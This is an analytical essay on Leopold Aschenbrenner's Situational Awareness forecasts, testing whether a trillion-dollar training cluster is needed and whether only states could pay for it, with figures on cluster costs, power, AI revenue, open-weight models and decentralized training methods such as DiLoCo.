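# Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster and the claim that only states can build superintelligence

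## What did Aschenbrenner argue in 2024?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series of essays about the next decade of artificial intelligence. It forecasts that by about 2030 a single facility for training AI will cost more than $1 trillion, and that by then the US government will be leading the effort to build AI systems much smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner uses cost to predict that two or three developers will lead, but he expects the government to take over for other reasons, mostly to do with espionage, command and safety. Readers can easily merge the two forecasts into a claim he does not quite make, that only a state can afford the facility and so private firms, universities and citizens' groups will drop out.

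Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He already had an investment firm when the essay came out, and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party". Since July 2024 he has run a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that bets on AI developers and on the chips, power and data centres they need.

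Aschenbrenner's financial stake has since become very large. Son (2026), in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, reported that falling chip shares cut the fund's assets from $45 billion to around $10 billion in July 2026. The fund lost 65% in that quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). A week earlier, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) had estimated the fund's holding in Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, at $5 billion. Aschenbrenner gains if investors believe his first forecast, of the buildout, and he closed his 2024 chapter on clusters with a hint that shares in the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC were still too cheap. His financial interest in the second forecast is less clear, because a government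 that merged the AI labs might enrich their shareholders or wipe them out.

### From more compute to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner starts from compute, the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI model. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever has that file can run the model. Developers train on a cluster, which is a set of linked chips with their buildings and power supply. He prices a cluster by what it costs to build, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest for three months and because the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. He measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of 100.

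Aschenbrenner first argued that growth in compute would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI system able to do the work of an AI researcher or other skilled remote worker. He estimated that the compute used for the leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained from a given amount of compute, was growing about as fast. Together, these trends would increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

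He therefore expected a further 100,000-fold increase over GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, by the end of 2027. (On this trend, five factors of ten take five years. He mentions four, but GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, a little over five years before the end of 2027.) The increase from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 had been about the same size, and he compared that change to the one from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He thought a second such jump, along with what he calls "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them work as agents instead of chatbots, made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

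The trend lines are firmer than the step from five more orders of magnitude to a competent AI researcher. That step relies on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner admits is flawed, and assumes that developers would find a way around the looming shortage of new internet text to train on.

The second link, set out in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, is automated research. Once an AI system can do AI research, its owner can run many copies of it. Aschenbrenner estimated from the number of chips he expected to be in service by 2027 that these copies could do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon at ten times human speed or more. Human researchers were improving algorithmic efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude a decade. Automated researchers working ten times as fast would make a decade's progress in a year. The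 result would be superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, which he thought might arrive less than a year after AGI.

Aschenbrenner reckons that research effort would increase a million-fold, but he expects only a tenfold speed-up because the automated researchers would have to share the same limited compute for their experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. That could add a couple of years, which puts the tenfold speed-up in 2028 and superintelligence at the end of the decade.

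The objection Aschenbrenner found most compelling came from a friend, James Bradbury. If more research effort speeds up AI development so dramatically, Bradbury asked, why do the tens of thousands of academics already doing machine-learning research contribute so little to progress at the leading labs?

Aschenbrenner has since become more confident. In a November 2026 letter to his investors, he expected "full-on superintelligence in 2028", as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. His main reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, the second link in his argument. He estimates that this has made algorithmic progress two to three times faster, and he expects 2027 to bring roughly three years' worth of progress at the old pace, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a report by 晓静 (2026) for Tencent's technology channel.

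The third link is political, and *IV. The Project* sets it out. Aschenbrenner expected AI's growing abilities to frighten officials in Washington. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had got into the American labs. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start to ask whether the country needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. By "late 26/27/28" a government-led effort, which he calls The Project, would be under way. He did not expect it to start well. The Manhattan Project also started slowly, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research money and at first got only $6,000.

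### The strong argument and the text

If cost is to carry the whole weight, the argument has to go something like this:

1. Superintelligence needs a training cluster that costs about $1 trillion.
2. Only a state can pay for or organise a cluster of that size.
3. Small and distributed developers are therefore shut out.
4. So only a state can build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner supports the first premise only tentatively. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extrapolates the growth of the largest clusters to 2030 and estimates a cost above $1 trillion. This is a forecast of what developers will build, not of what superintelligence requires. He thinks it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, will be enough for AGI. He says only that the trillion-dollar cluster "might be" the one for training and running superintelligence, or the one for AGI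 if AGI turns out to be harder than expected.

His own account of automated research weakens the premise further. In that account, the five orders of magnitude between AGI and superintelligence come from better algorithms, which automated researchers find using existing clusters. If he is right, a developer that reached AGI on a $100 billion cluster could get much of the way to superintelligence without building a bigger one. More compute would still help, and he says that having the most will probably still matter after AGI, but that doesn't make a bigger cluster necessary.

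Only one sentence in the cluster chapter supports the second premise, and it is a guess: "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." Most of the chapter suggests the opposite. Aschenbrenner expected revenue from AI products to attract the capital, and argued that an AI system able to automate even a fraction of office work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. He thought companies in 2024 were willing enough to spend but lacked power, land and permits. At the end of the discussion, he added national security as a further motive for spending in case the commercial one fell short.

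He comes closer to the second premise in the chapter on The Project, where Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. He says Congress will probably have to be involved because the sums are so large. But in his story the government steps in out of fear for national security, not because of the cluster's cost, and the trillion-dollar cluster goes up after that, at record speed.

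He does assert the third premise, though in a footnote about open-source AI. He expects "2-3 or so leading players" and no community of independent programmers building AGI, because clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the labs now keep their best algorithms secret. This can be true even if the second premise is false. Microsoft or Google may be able to afford a cluster that no university could, and in that case the high price would exclude small developers but leave the field to a few very large companies rather than a state.

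Aschenbrenner concludes that "No startup can handle superintelligence," which is different from claiming that only states can build it. Much of the chapter warns about what would happen if a private lab did build it. The lab's chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government, and the model's weights would spread to dozens of rogue states. He adds that if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow, of course the federal government would step in. There would be no need to worry about any of this if only a state could build superintelligence.

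Aschenbrenner gives five reasons for government control: the military importance of superintelligence, the need for a legitimate chain of command, security against foreign spies, safety, and the need to stabilise a dangerous international situation. He considers security nearly sufficient by itself because, as he argues in *lock down the labs*, no company could keep its weights from a determined great power without the government's help. His reasons do not include companies being unable to afford the cluster.

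### What sort of claim, and what sort of project

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, not normative. He says the government will end up in charge of superintelligence whether we like it or not, and he treats how well it does the job as a separate matter. But he is plainly making a normative claim too, since much of the same chapter explains why The Project is "the only way", and he repeatedly says we will need the government.

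Aschenbrenner's claim that Washington will take over superintelligence development could be true without his claim that it should, and vice versa. Washington might take over and handle it badly, a possibility he takes seriously, or it might never take over even if it should. He connects the two claims by assuming that once officials grasp what superintelligence is, they will find his reasons as persuasive as he does and act on them. Events from late 2026 onwards, when his predicted window opens, can count for or against this prediction about how governments behave, but cannot by themselves show who ought to be in control.

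The Project is also less of a state enterprise than its name suggests. Aschenbrenner expects a smoother arrangement than literal nationalisation, in which the big cloud companies, the AI labs and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts. The government's role might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He says the researchers need not be on the military's payroll, though he does not rule that out. The labs would merge into the national effort more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his, and suggest some pressure), and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He would also have the Senate confirm the key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project and he does not want to repeat that.

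He considers this plan "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. Private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Under his plan, companies would help develop the whole system and could sell civilian versions once the initial danger had passed, while the government would keep the military uses. He cites the precedent of Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

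This makes "only states can build superintelligence" an even less accurate summary of what he wrote. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets, but the government decides what they are for and who may have them. If The Project took the form he expects, private engineers might well train the first superintelligence under state authority, on clusters that private companies built.

Paying for the cluster, building it and commanding it are thus separate jobs, and the strong argument works only if one party does all three. Without that assumption, three questions have to be answered separately, each on its own evidence: who can pay for the largest clusters, who is shut out by the cost, and who should be in charge of what the clusters produce.

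## Would a training cluster cost a trillion dollars, and could only a state pay for it?

Aschenbrenner gets to the trillion-dollar cluster by extending a single trend. He starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and assumes that the largest cluster will grow tenfold every two years. He measures size in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. These are his figures, which he calls rough:

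| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

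### The arithmetic

An H100 costs about $25,000, and Aschenbrenner assumes that chips make up half the cost of a cluster. The other half pays for the building, power, cooling, networking and staff. Each H100-equivalent therefore costs about $50,000 installed. Ten thousand of them cost $500 million, as in the first row, and 100 million cost $5 trillion.

To bring that down to $1 trillion, a dollar has to buy five times as much computing capacity. At the 35% annual improvement Aschenbrenner suggests, that takes about 5.4 years (ln 5 ÷ ln 1.35), or until late 2029 counting from mid-2024.

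Aschenbrenner seems to have picked 35% to match his trillion-dollar estimate. In the same passage he cites data showing less than a tenfold improvement over the previous decade, which is under 26% a year, and he expects progress to slow if anything. At 26%, the 2030 cluster would cost about $1.26 trillion. That still fits his "$1T+", and he allows that $1 trillion might buy three times as much capacity as he assumes.

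The growth rate matters much more. The table below shows six years of growth from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024. The third row uses Aschenbrenner's growth rate.

| Yearly growth in cluster size | H100-equivalents in 2030 | Cost at 2024 prices | Cost if performance per dollar rises 26% a year | Cost if it rises 35% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 6.4 million | $320 billion | $80 billion | $53 billion |
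| 2.5× | 24 million | $1.2 trillion | $310 billion | $200 billion |
| 3.2× | 100 million | $5 trillion | $1.26 trillion | $830 billion |
| 4× | 410 million | $20 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion |

Growth of 2.5 times a year instead of 3.2 cuts the bill by three-quarters.

Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that an H100 needs about 1.4 kW of power once cooling, networking and storage are included. He rounds this down to 1 kW per H100-equivalent to allow for more efficient chips. A hundred million of them would draw 100 GW, or 876 TWh over a year. The US generates about 4,250 TWh a year, so one cluster would use about a fifth of that.

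### A smaller forecast

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, and power needs doubled every year. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

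Those chips would be far faster than an H100. The 2030 system's projected performance is 100 times that of Colossus, the xAI system that led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. That is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, a fifth of what Aschenbrenner expects.

The $200 billion covers only hardware, not buildings or power plants. Aschenbrenner estimates that chips and networking make up a bit over 60% of a cluster's cost. At that ratio, the whole cluster would cost about $330 billion, a third of his $1 trillion figure.

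The gap in power is wider, and here Pilz and colleagues have the better argument. They found that computing per watt improved by 34% a year, while Aschenbrenner allows for one modest gain. Six more years at that rate would cut the power needed per H100-equivalent from 1.4 kW to about 0.24 kW, so his 100-million-chip cluster would need about 24 GW instead of 100 GW. Aschenbrenner says, however, that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect developers to use the same power to get more compute.

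The dataset has weaknesses. It covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and stops in early 2025, so it would miss any later acceleration. Pilz and colleagues say their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases.

Pilz and colleagues also found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. Developers use the spare capacity for experiments and other work, but they could have trained the same models on much smaller clusters.

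### The record so far

Aschenbrenner's trend, extended from GPT-4 in August 2022, gives about 195,000 H100-equivalents for March 2025, close to the 200,000 in Colossus. At $50,000 each, the Colossus chips should have cost $10 billion. Pilz and colleagues estimate $7 billion for the hardware, which comes to nearly $12 billion when buildings and power are added at Aschenbrenner's ratio. Colossus needed 300 MW, more than the 200 MW implied by his figure of 1 kW per chip. The two forecasts roughly agree about 2025 but differ on the growth after it.

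Training one model on all those chips is harder than installing them. The largest known training jobs of mid-2025 used about 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, around half the number on his trend line.

Aschenbrenner forecast a 1 GW cluster for 2026. The investing site Stock Alarm rates this forecast as correct, but it counts announced clusters as well as operating ones, and a site's announced capacity can be much larger than its operating capacity. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates will eventually have 5 GW, but the plan for the third quarter of 2026 was 200 MW.

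Aschenbrenner seems to have underestimated total spending. He expected yearly AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion by 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes Stephen Witt of the *New Yorker*, who wrote in November 2026 that spending on AI infrastructure already rivalled the US defence budget. That budget is about $1 trillion, so spending may have reached his 2027 level a year early. But companies spread the money over many sites and use much of it to serve customers, so a trillion dollars a year doesn't imply a trillion-dollar cluster.

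Revenue has come later than he hoped. By naively extending OpenAI's growth, he estimated that a big technology company would have AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The Information reported that Microsoft's AI revenue passed $9.25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is about $37 billion a year and includes sales of computing to OpenAI. Anthropic, which was not on his list, came closer. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese report on Aschenbrenner's November letter to his investors.

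### Kannegieter's objections

The buildout depends on models continuing to improve, because investors will stop paying for bigger clusters if they don't. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted that they would improve fast enough to reach AGI by 2027. He did not dispute the cost or power figures. He made four main objections:

- GPT-4 was not really as clever as a bright high-school student, since it failed at jobs that such students can do.
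- Language models match patterns and cannot reason. GPT-4 got under 10% of sums right once the numbers had five digits, and the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people average 84%.
- Good public training text might run out around 2028, and much human expertise was never written down at all.
- Nobody knew how to stop models from making things up, and a research system that did so even occasionally would be useless.

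The second objection is out of date. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC in December 2024, four months after Kannegieter wrote. Most of the fourth objection is out of date too. According to 晓静's account of the November letter, AI agents at Anthropic work 19 hours for each hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. More code isn't the same as more progress, and 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026) points out that most such figures come from the companies themselves. Still, the researchers evidently find the agents at least somewhat useful.

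The shortage of text hasn't stopped progress either. Using Anthropic's internal data, the evaluator METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

Kannegieter's point about unwritten expertise has held up better. METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and Aschenbrenner concedes in the letter that some research still needs human judgement. He also concedes that researchers with 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce. Kannegieter was also right that the comparison with schoolchildren is a poor basis for predicting a date.

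### Who could pay?

Aschenbrenner's own precedents count against the idea that only a state could pay. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, which would be about $100 billion a year today. Private investors have spent far more. From 1841 to 1850 they put about 40% of a year's British GDP into railways, and the same share of US GDP today would be about $11 trillion over a decade. That averages 4% of GDP a year, ten times the Manhattan Project's peak rate. American telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001.

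Governments have spent more than $1 trillion on a single effort only in wartime. Aschenbrenner notes that the US borrowed over 60% of its GDP in the Second World War, equivalent to more than $17 trillion today. A $1 trillion cluster would cost the US government about as much as a year of peacetime defence spending.

The railway comparison has two flaws. Many companies built many lines, so no single failure could wipe out the whole investment, whereas a trillion-dollar cluster puts all the money into one project. Railway track also lasts for decades, while AI chips lose their value in a few years, so a cluster has to earn back its cost quickly.

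Companies overtook governments as the main owners of AI supercomputers before the latest boom. Pilz and colleagues found that the private share of computing performance in their data rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

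Even a fairly small company can now sign contracts on the scale of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Fortune (2025) reports that on a podcast released at the end of October 2025, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company could commit to spending $1.4 trillion when its yearly revenue was reportedly $13 billion. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion.

Companies may struggle to pay for the deals they sign. Fortune (2025) said in a second report that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion that year and to have operating losses in 2028 equal to roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue. It can't build on that scale without outside funding. Even the richest companies have little cash to spare. The Information reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026. Companies in that position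 have to borrow, sell shares or slow down.

Some of the demand may also be weaker than it looks. 虎嗅网 cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements about circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their customers, who spend the money on the suppliers' products. Nvidia disclosed $99 billion of equity investments in August 2026, according to The Information. The more of that money the recipients spend on Nvidia's chips, the less Nvidia's sales indicate what AI users will pay.

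### The November 2026 forecasts

The answer therefore depends on revenue, and Aschenbrenner's latest forecasts are extraordinarily high. In the letter, he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He suggests two ways this could happen. AI could take a small share of the roughly $30 trillion that the world pays white-collar workers each year, or 50,000 users could each spend $20 million a year on Anthropic's model Claude. His own fund was spending at a rate of about $18 million a year in November, which makes the second route a little more plausible than it sounds, but one fund run by a believer in AI is weak evidence that 50,000 customers would spend that much.

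Other forecasters expect much less revenue. Aschenbrenner himself says professional investors expect Anthropic to reach $120–200 billion a year by the end of 2027. OpenAI projected revenue of $284 billion for 2030, and The Information doubted that anyone could take forecasts that far out seriously. Two companies with that much revenue would together bring in about $570 billion in 2030, little more than half of what he expects for 2027.

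Whether the cluster is affordable depends on these differences. According to the letter, Anthropic's profit margin is 42% after the cost of computing for training. If that margin held, combined revenue of $1 trillion would yield about $420 billion a year, enough to pay for a trillion-dollar cluster in under two and a half years. Anthropic alone, with revenue of $120–200 billion, would make $50–84 billion a year and need 12 to 20 years. It could pay for the $330 billion cluster implied by Pilz and colleagues in four to seven years, or sooner with partners.

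His forecast for the price of computing would make building even more attractive. He expects the price to reach $26 by 2029 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity used, compared with a market expectation of $1.66. A 1 GW cluster costing $50 billion would earn about $14.5 billion a year at the market's price and $228 billion at his, enough to recover its cost in under three months, ignoring running costs. But his price can't hold at the scale he predicts, because a 100 GW cluster would have to earn nearly $23 trillion a year, most of the output of the US economy.

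The letter's dates also undermine the link between superintelligence and a trillion-dollar cluster. 凤凰网 reports that Aschenbrenner expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, followed by superhuman AI researchers at the end of the year. He admits that he assumed the curve behind these figures rather than fitting it to data. But if superintelligence arrives in 2028, as he expects, it will come two years before his trillion-dollar cluster. Based on his 2024 table, the largest cluster in 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the trend in Pilz and colleagues gives only about $55 billion of hardware.

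A state might still have to pay if AI sold poorly and the US government wanted the largest cluster anyway for national security, but Aschenbrenner expects AI to sell very well.

### Permits, power and land

A better case for needing the state is that even a company with enough money needs permission to build. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that power was the tightest constraint, and Pilz and colleagues reached the same conclusion about growth to 2030. A site needs land, environmental approval and usually a grid connection, and governments control much of that. Aschenbrenner wanted the federal government to exempt projects from environmental review, speed up permits for power lines, override utility regulation and open up federal land.

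Aschenbrenner did not think the power itself would be hard to find or pay for. He estimated that gas plants for a 100 GW cluster would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's cost, and that 40 rigs could drill the necessary 1,200 wells in under a year. By his other figures, even the most efficient plants would need about 1,440 wells, so a full year is more likely. He expected generators and turbines to be the harder part.

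Private companies have since started on much of this. Dubach counts over 250 GW of new gas capacity in development in the US, including a 5 GW project in West Texas by Microsoft, Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1. Williams, a gas pipeline company, has committed $5 billion to turbines that supply customers without going through the grid. Companies cancel many planned power plants, and not all of this capacity would supply AI. But the firms involved evidently think they can build power stations without a national consortium.

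Governments can also decide who gets the chips. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to G42 of Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia. Aschenbrenner had warned against this kind of buildout in the Gulf. State-backed money helps pay for AI there, so governments are possible buyers of a giant cluster, though not the only ones.

The British railways also needed the state's permission, though private shareholders paid for the track. Each company had to get an Act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, and Parliament could refuse.

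## Does the cost shut out small, distributed and citizen-owned developers?

In a footnote on open source in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected high costs and secret algorithms to leave only two or three leading players. He expected open models to play a smaller role, staying a couple of years behind the leaders but still helping to spread the benefits of AI.

Aschenbrenner was right that there would be few leaders. In late 2026 the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. But clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars can't be the reason there are so few leaders yet, since his table doesn't show such clusters until 2028.

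Aschenbrenner was too pessimistic about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the top open-weight models were four months behind on average in the first five months of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private-test figure is probably nearer the truth, but even ten months is less than half the lag he expected.

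Diffuse development, meaning development by many independent or widely owned parties, comes in at least four kinds, and cost affects each differently. A small team can train its own model, volunteers can pool their machines over the internet, groups can adapt an open-weight model that somebody else trained, and the public or a cooperative can own a large cluster.

### Small teams

Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Epoch's more speculative estimates for two American models from summer 2025 are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

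A small team would rent its chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on such servers, and its figures imply about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per server per hour. At that speed and price, renting the chips to train Kimi K2.5 would cost about $19 million, compared with $215 million for GPT-5 and $1.6 billion for Grok 4.

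These sums cover only the final training run. Judging by the spare capacity that Pilz and colleagues found, experiments and failed runs could make the total cost ten times higher. A model like Kimi K2.5 would then cost roughly $190 million, excluding salaries. A well-funded start-up could afford that, though a university department could not.

Some companies that are small by American standards compete. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, made GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The leaders also haven't bought all the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced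 developers together probably used less than half.

*Situational Awareness* lists "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics" among the plans that make a "category error" about superintelligence. At the rental prices above, $300 million would pay for about 15 final training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's, enough for a lot of independent research. But it would cover less than a fifth of Grok 4's final run, so Aschenbrenner is right that it wouldn't put academics at the frontier.

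### Pooling machines over the internet

In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same version of the model and share their updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

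DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It gets around the problem by making the machines communicate much less often:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for anything from 30 to 500 steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives its total change.
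4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting copy. All the copies now match again, and the next round begins.

If θ is the starting model and θᵣ is the model at site r after training alone, the next shared model is θ − α × the average of (θ − θᵣ) across sites. With α = 1, this is the average of all the sites' models.

Compression cuts the traffic further. In the Covenant-72B run, each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, at 14 bits each (two for the value and twelve for its position) instead of 32 bits for every value. This made the message 146 times smaller. Each site added what it left out to the next round's changes, so the information was delayed rather than lost. Sites trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds communicating.

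The method is less efficient than training in one place because the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. Each site must also hold the whole model. Covenant-72B's training was open to anyone with eight B200 GPUs, but Cruz objects that almost nobody could join on those terms.

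The alternative is to split the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues did this in *Agora* (2026) with 330 machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and the network still reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster.

The table compares four recent training runs. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The compute figures use the standard approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens.

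| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute was larger by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times |

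Orion-100B is the largest by parameters, but its developer stopped it after two days to save money. It also ran on 48 rented chips in five US data centres, so it tested the technology but not whether strangers would pool their machines.

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. This pooled project was therefore nearly three years behind, a much longer lag than the Chinese labs had. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) counted about 160 chips in the run and noted that frontier developers use tens or hundreds of thousands.

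Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI used two precedents to judge how long the growth could last. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could in 100 days have trained a model with about as much compute as GPT-4. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, enough to build a gigawatt AI site. These precedents suggest that today's pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and Epoch AI concludes that they won't reach the frontier this decade.

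That forecast may be too high. Epoch AI put the largest pooled runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so 20-fold growth would mean a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B reached a twenty-fifth of that, and the later runs in the table are smaller. Epoch AI also seems to overestimate the Covenant network's speed by a factor of ten. It puts the network at 300 times slower than the largest data centres, but twenty servers at the speed that Lidin and colleagues report would be about 3,500 times slower.

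The richest developers can also use distributed training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by communities over the internet from training by big cloud companies across several of their own sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over ordinary links between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster may therefore not need to be in one place, but splitting it up wouldn't make it cheaper or give it more owners.

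### Adapting and catching up

Adapting an open-weight model is the cheapest way for small developers to enter the field, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The work needs little compute. In a test that Clark describes, AI agents had ten hours on a single H100 to adapt small open models to a set of benchmarks. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for human teams.

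For most purposes an adapted model is good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model.

But a group that adapts models depends on a company's willingness to release them. Alibaba already keeps some of its models to itself, including Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as available only through the company's own service. If the releases stopped, the developers who made the hundred thousand derivatives could not necessarily train the next model themselves.

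Small developers can also wait for prices to fall. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year, a given result becomes 100 times cheaper in four years. A result that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $10 million, and one that costs $100 billion today would fall to that price in eight years.

Followers have recently cut the compute they need faster than Aschenbrenner's rate. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 at 150 and Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, at 148, a difference well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, on the estimates above. At Aschenbrenner's rate, the compute required would have fallen by less than half in that time.

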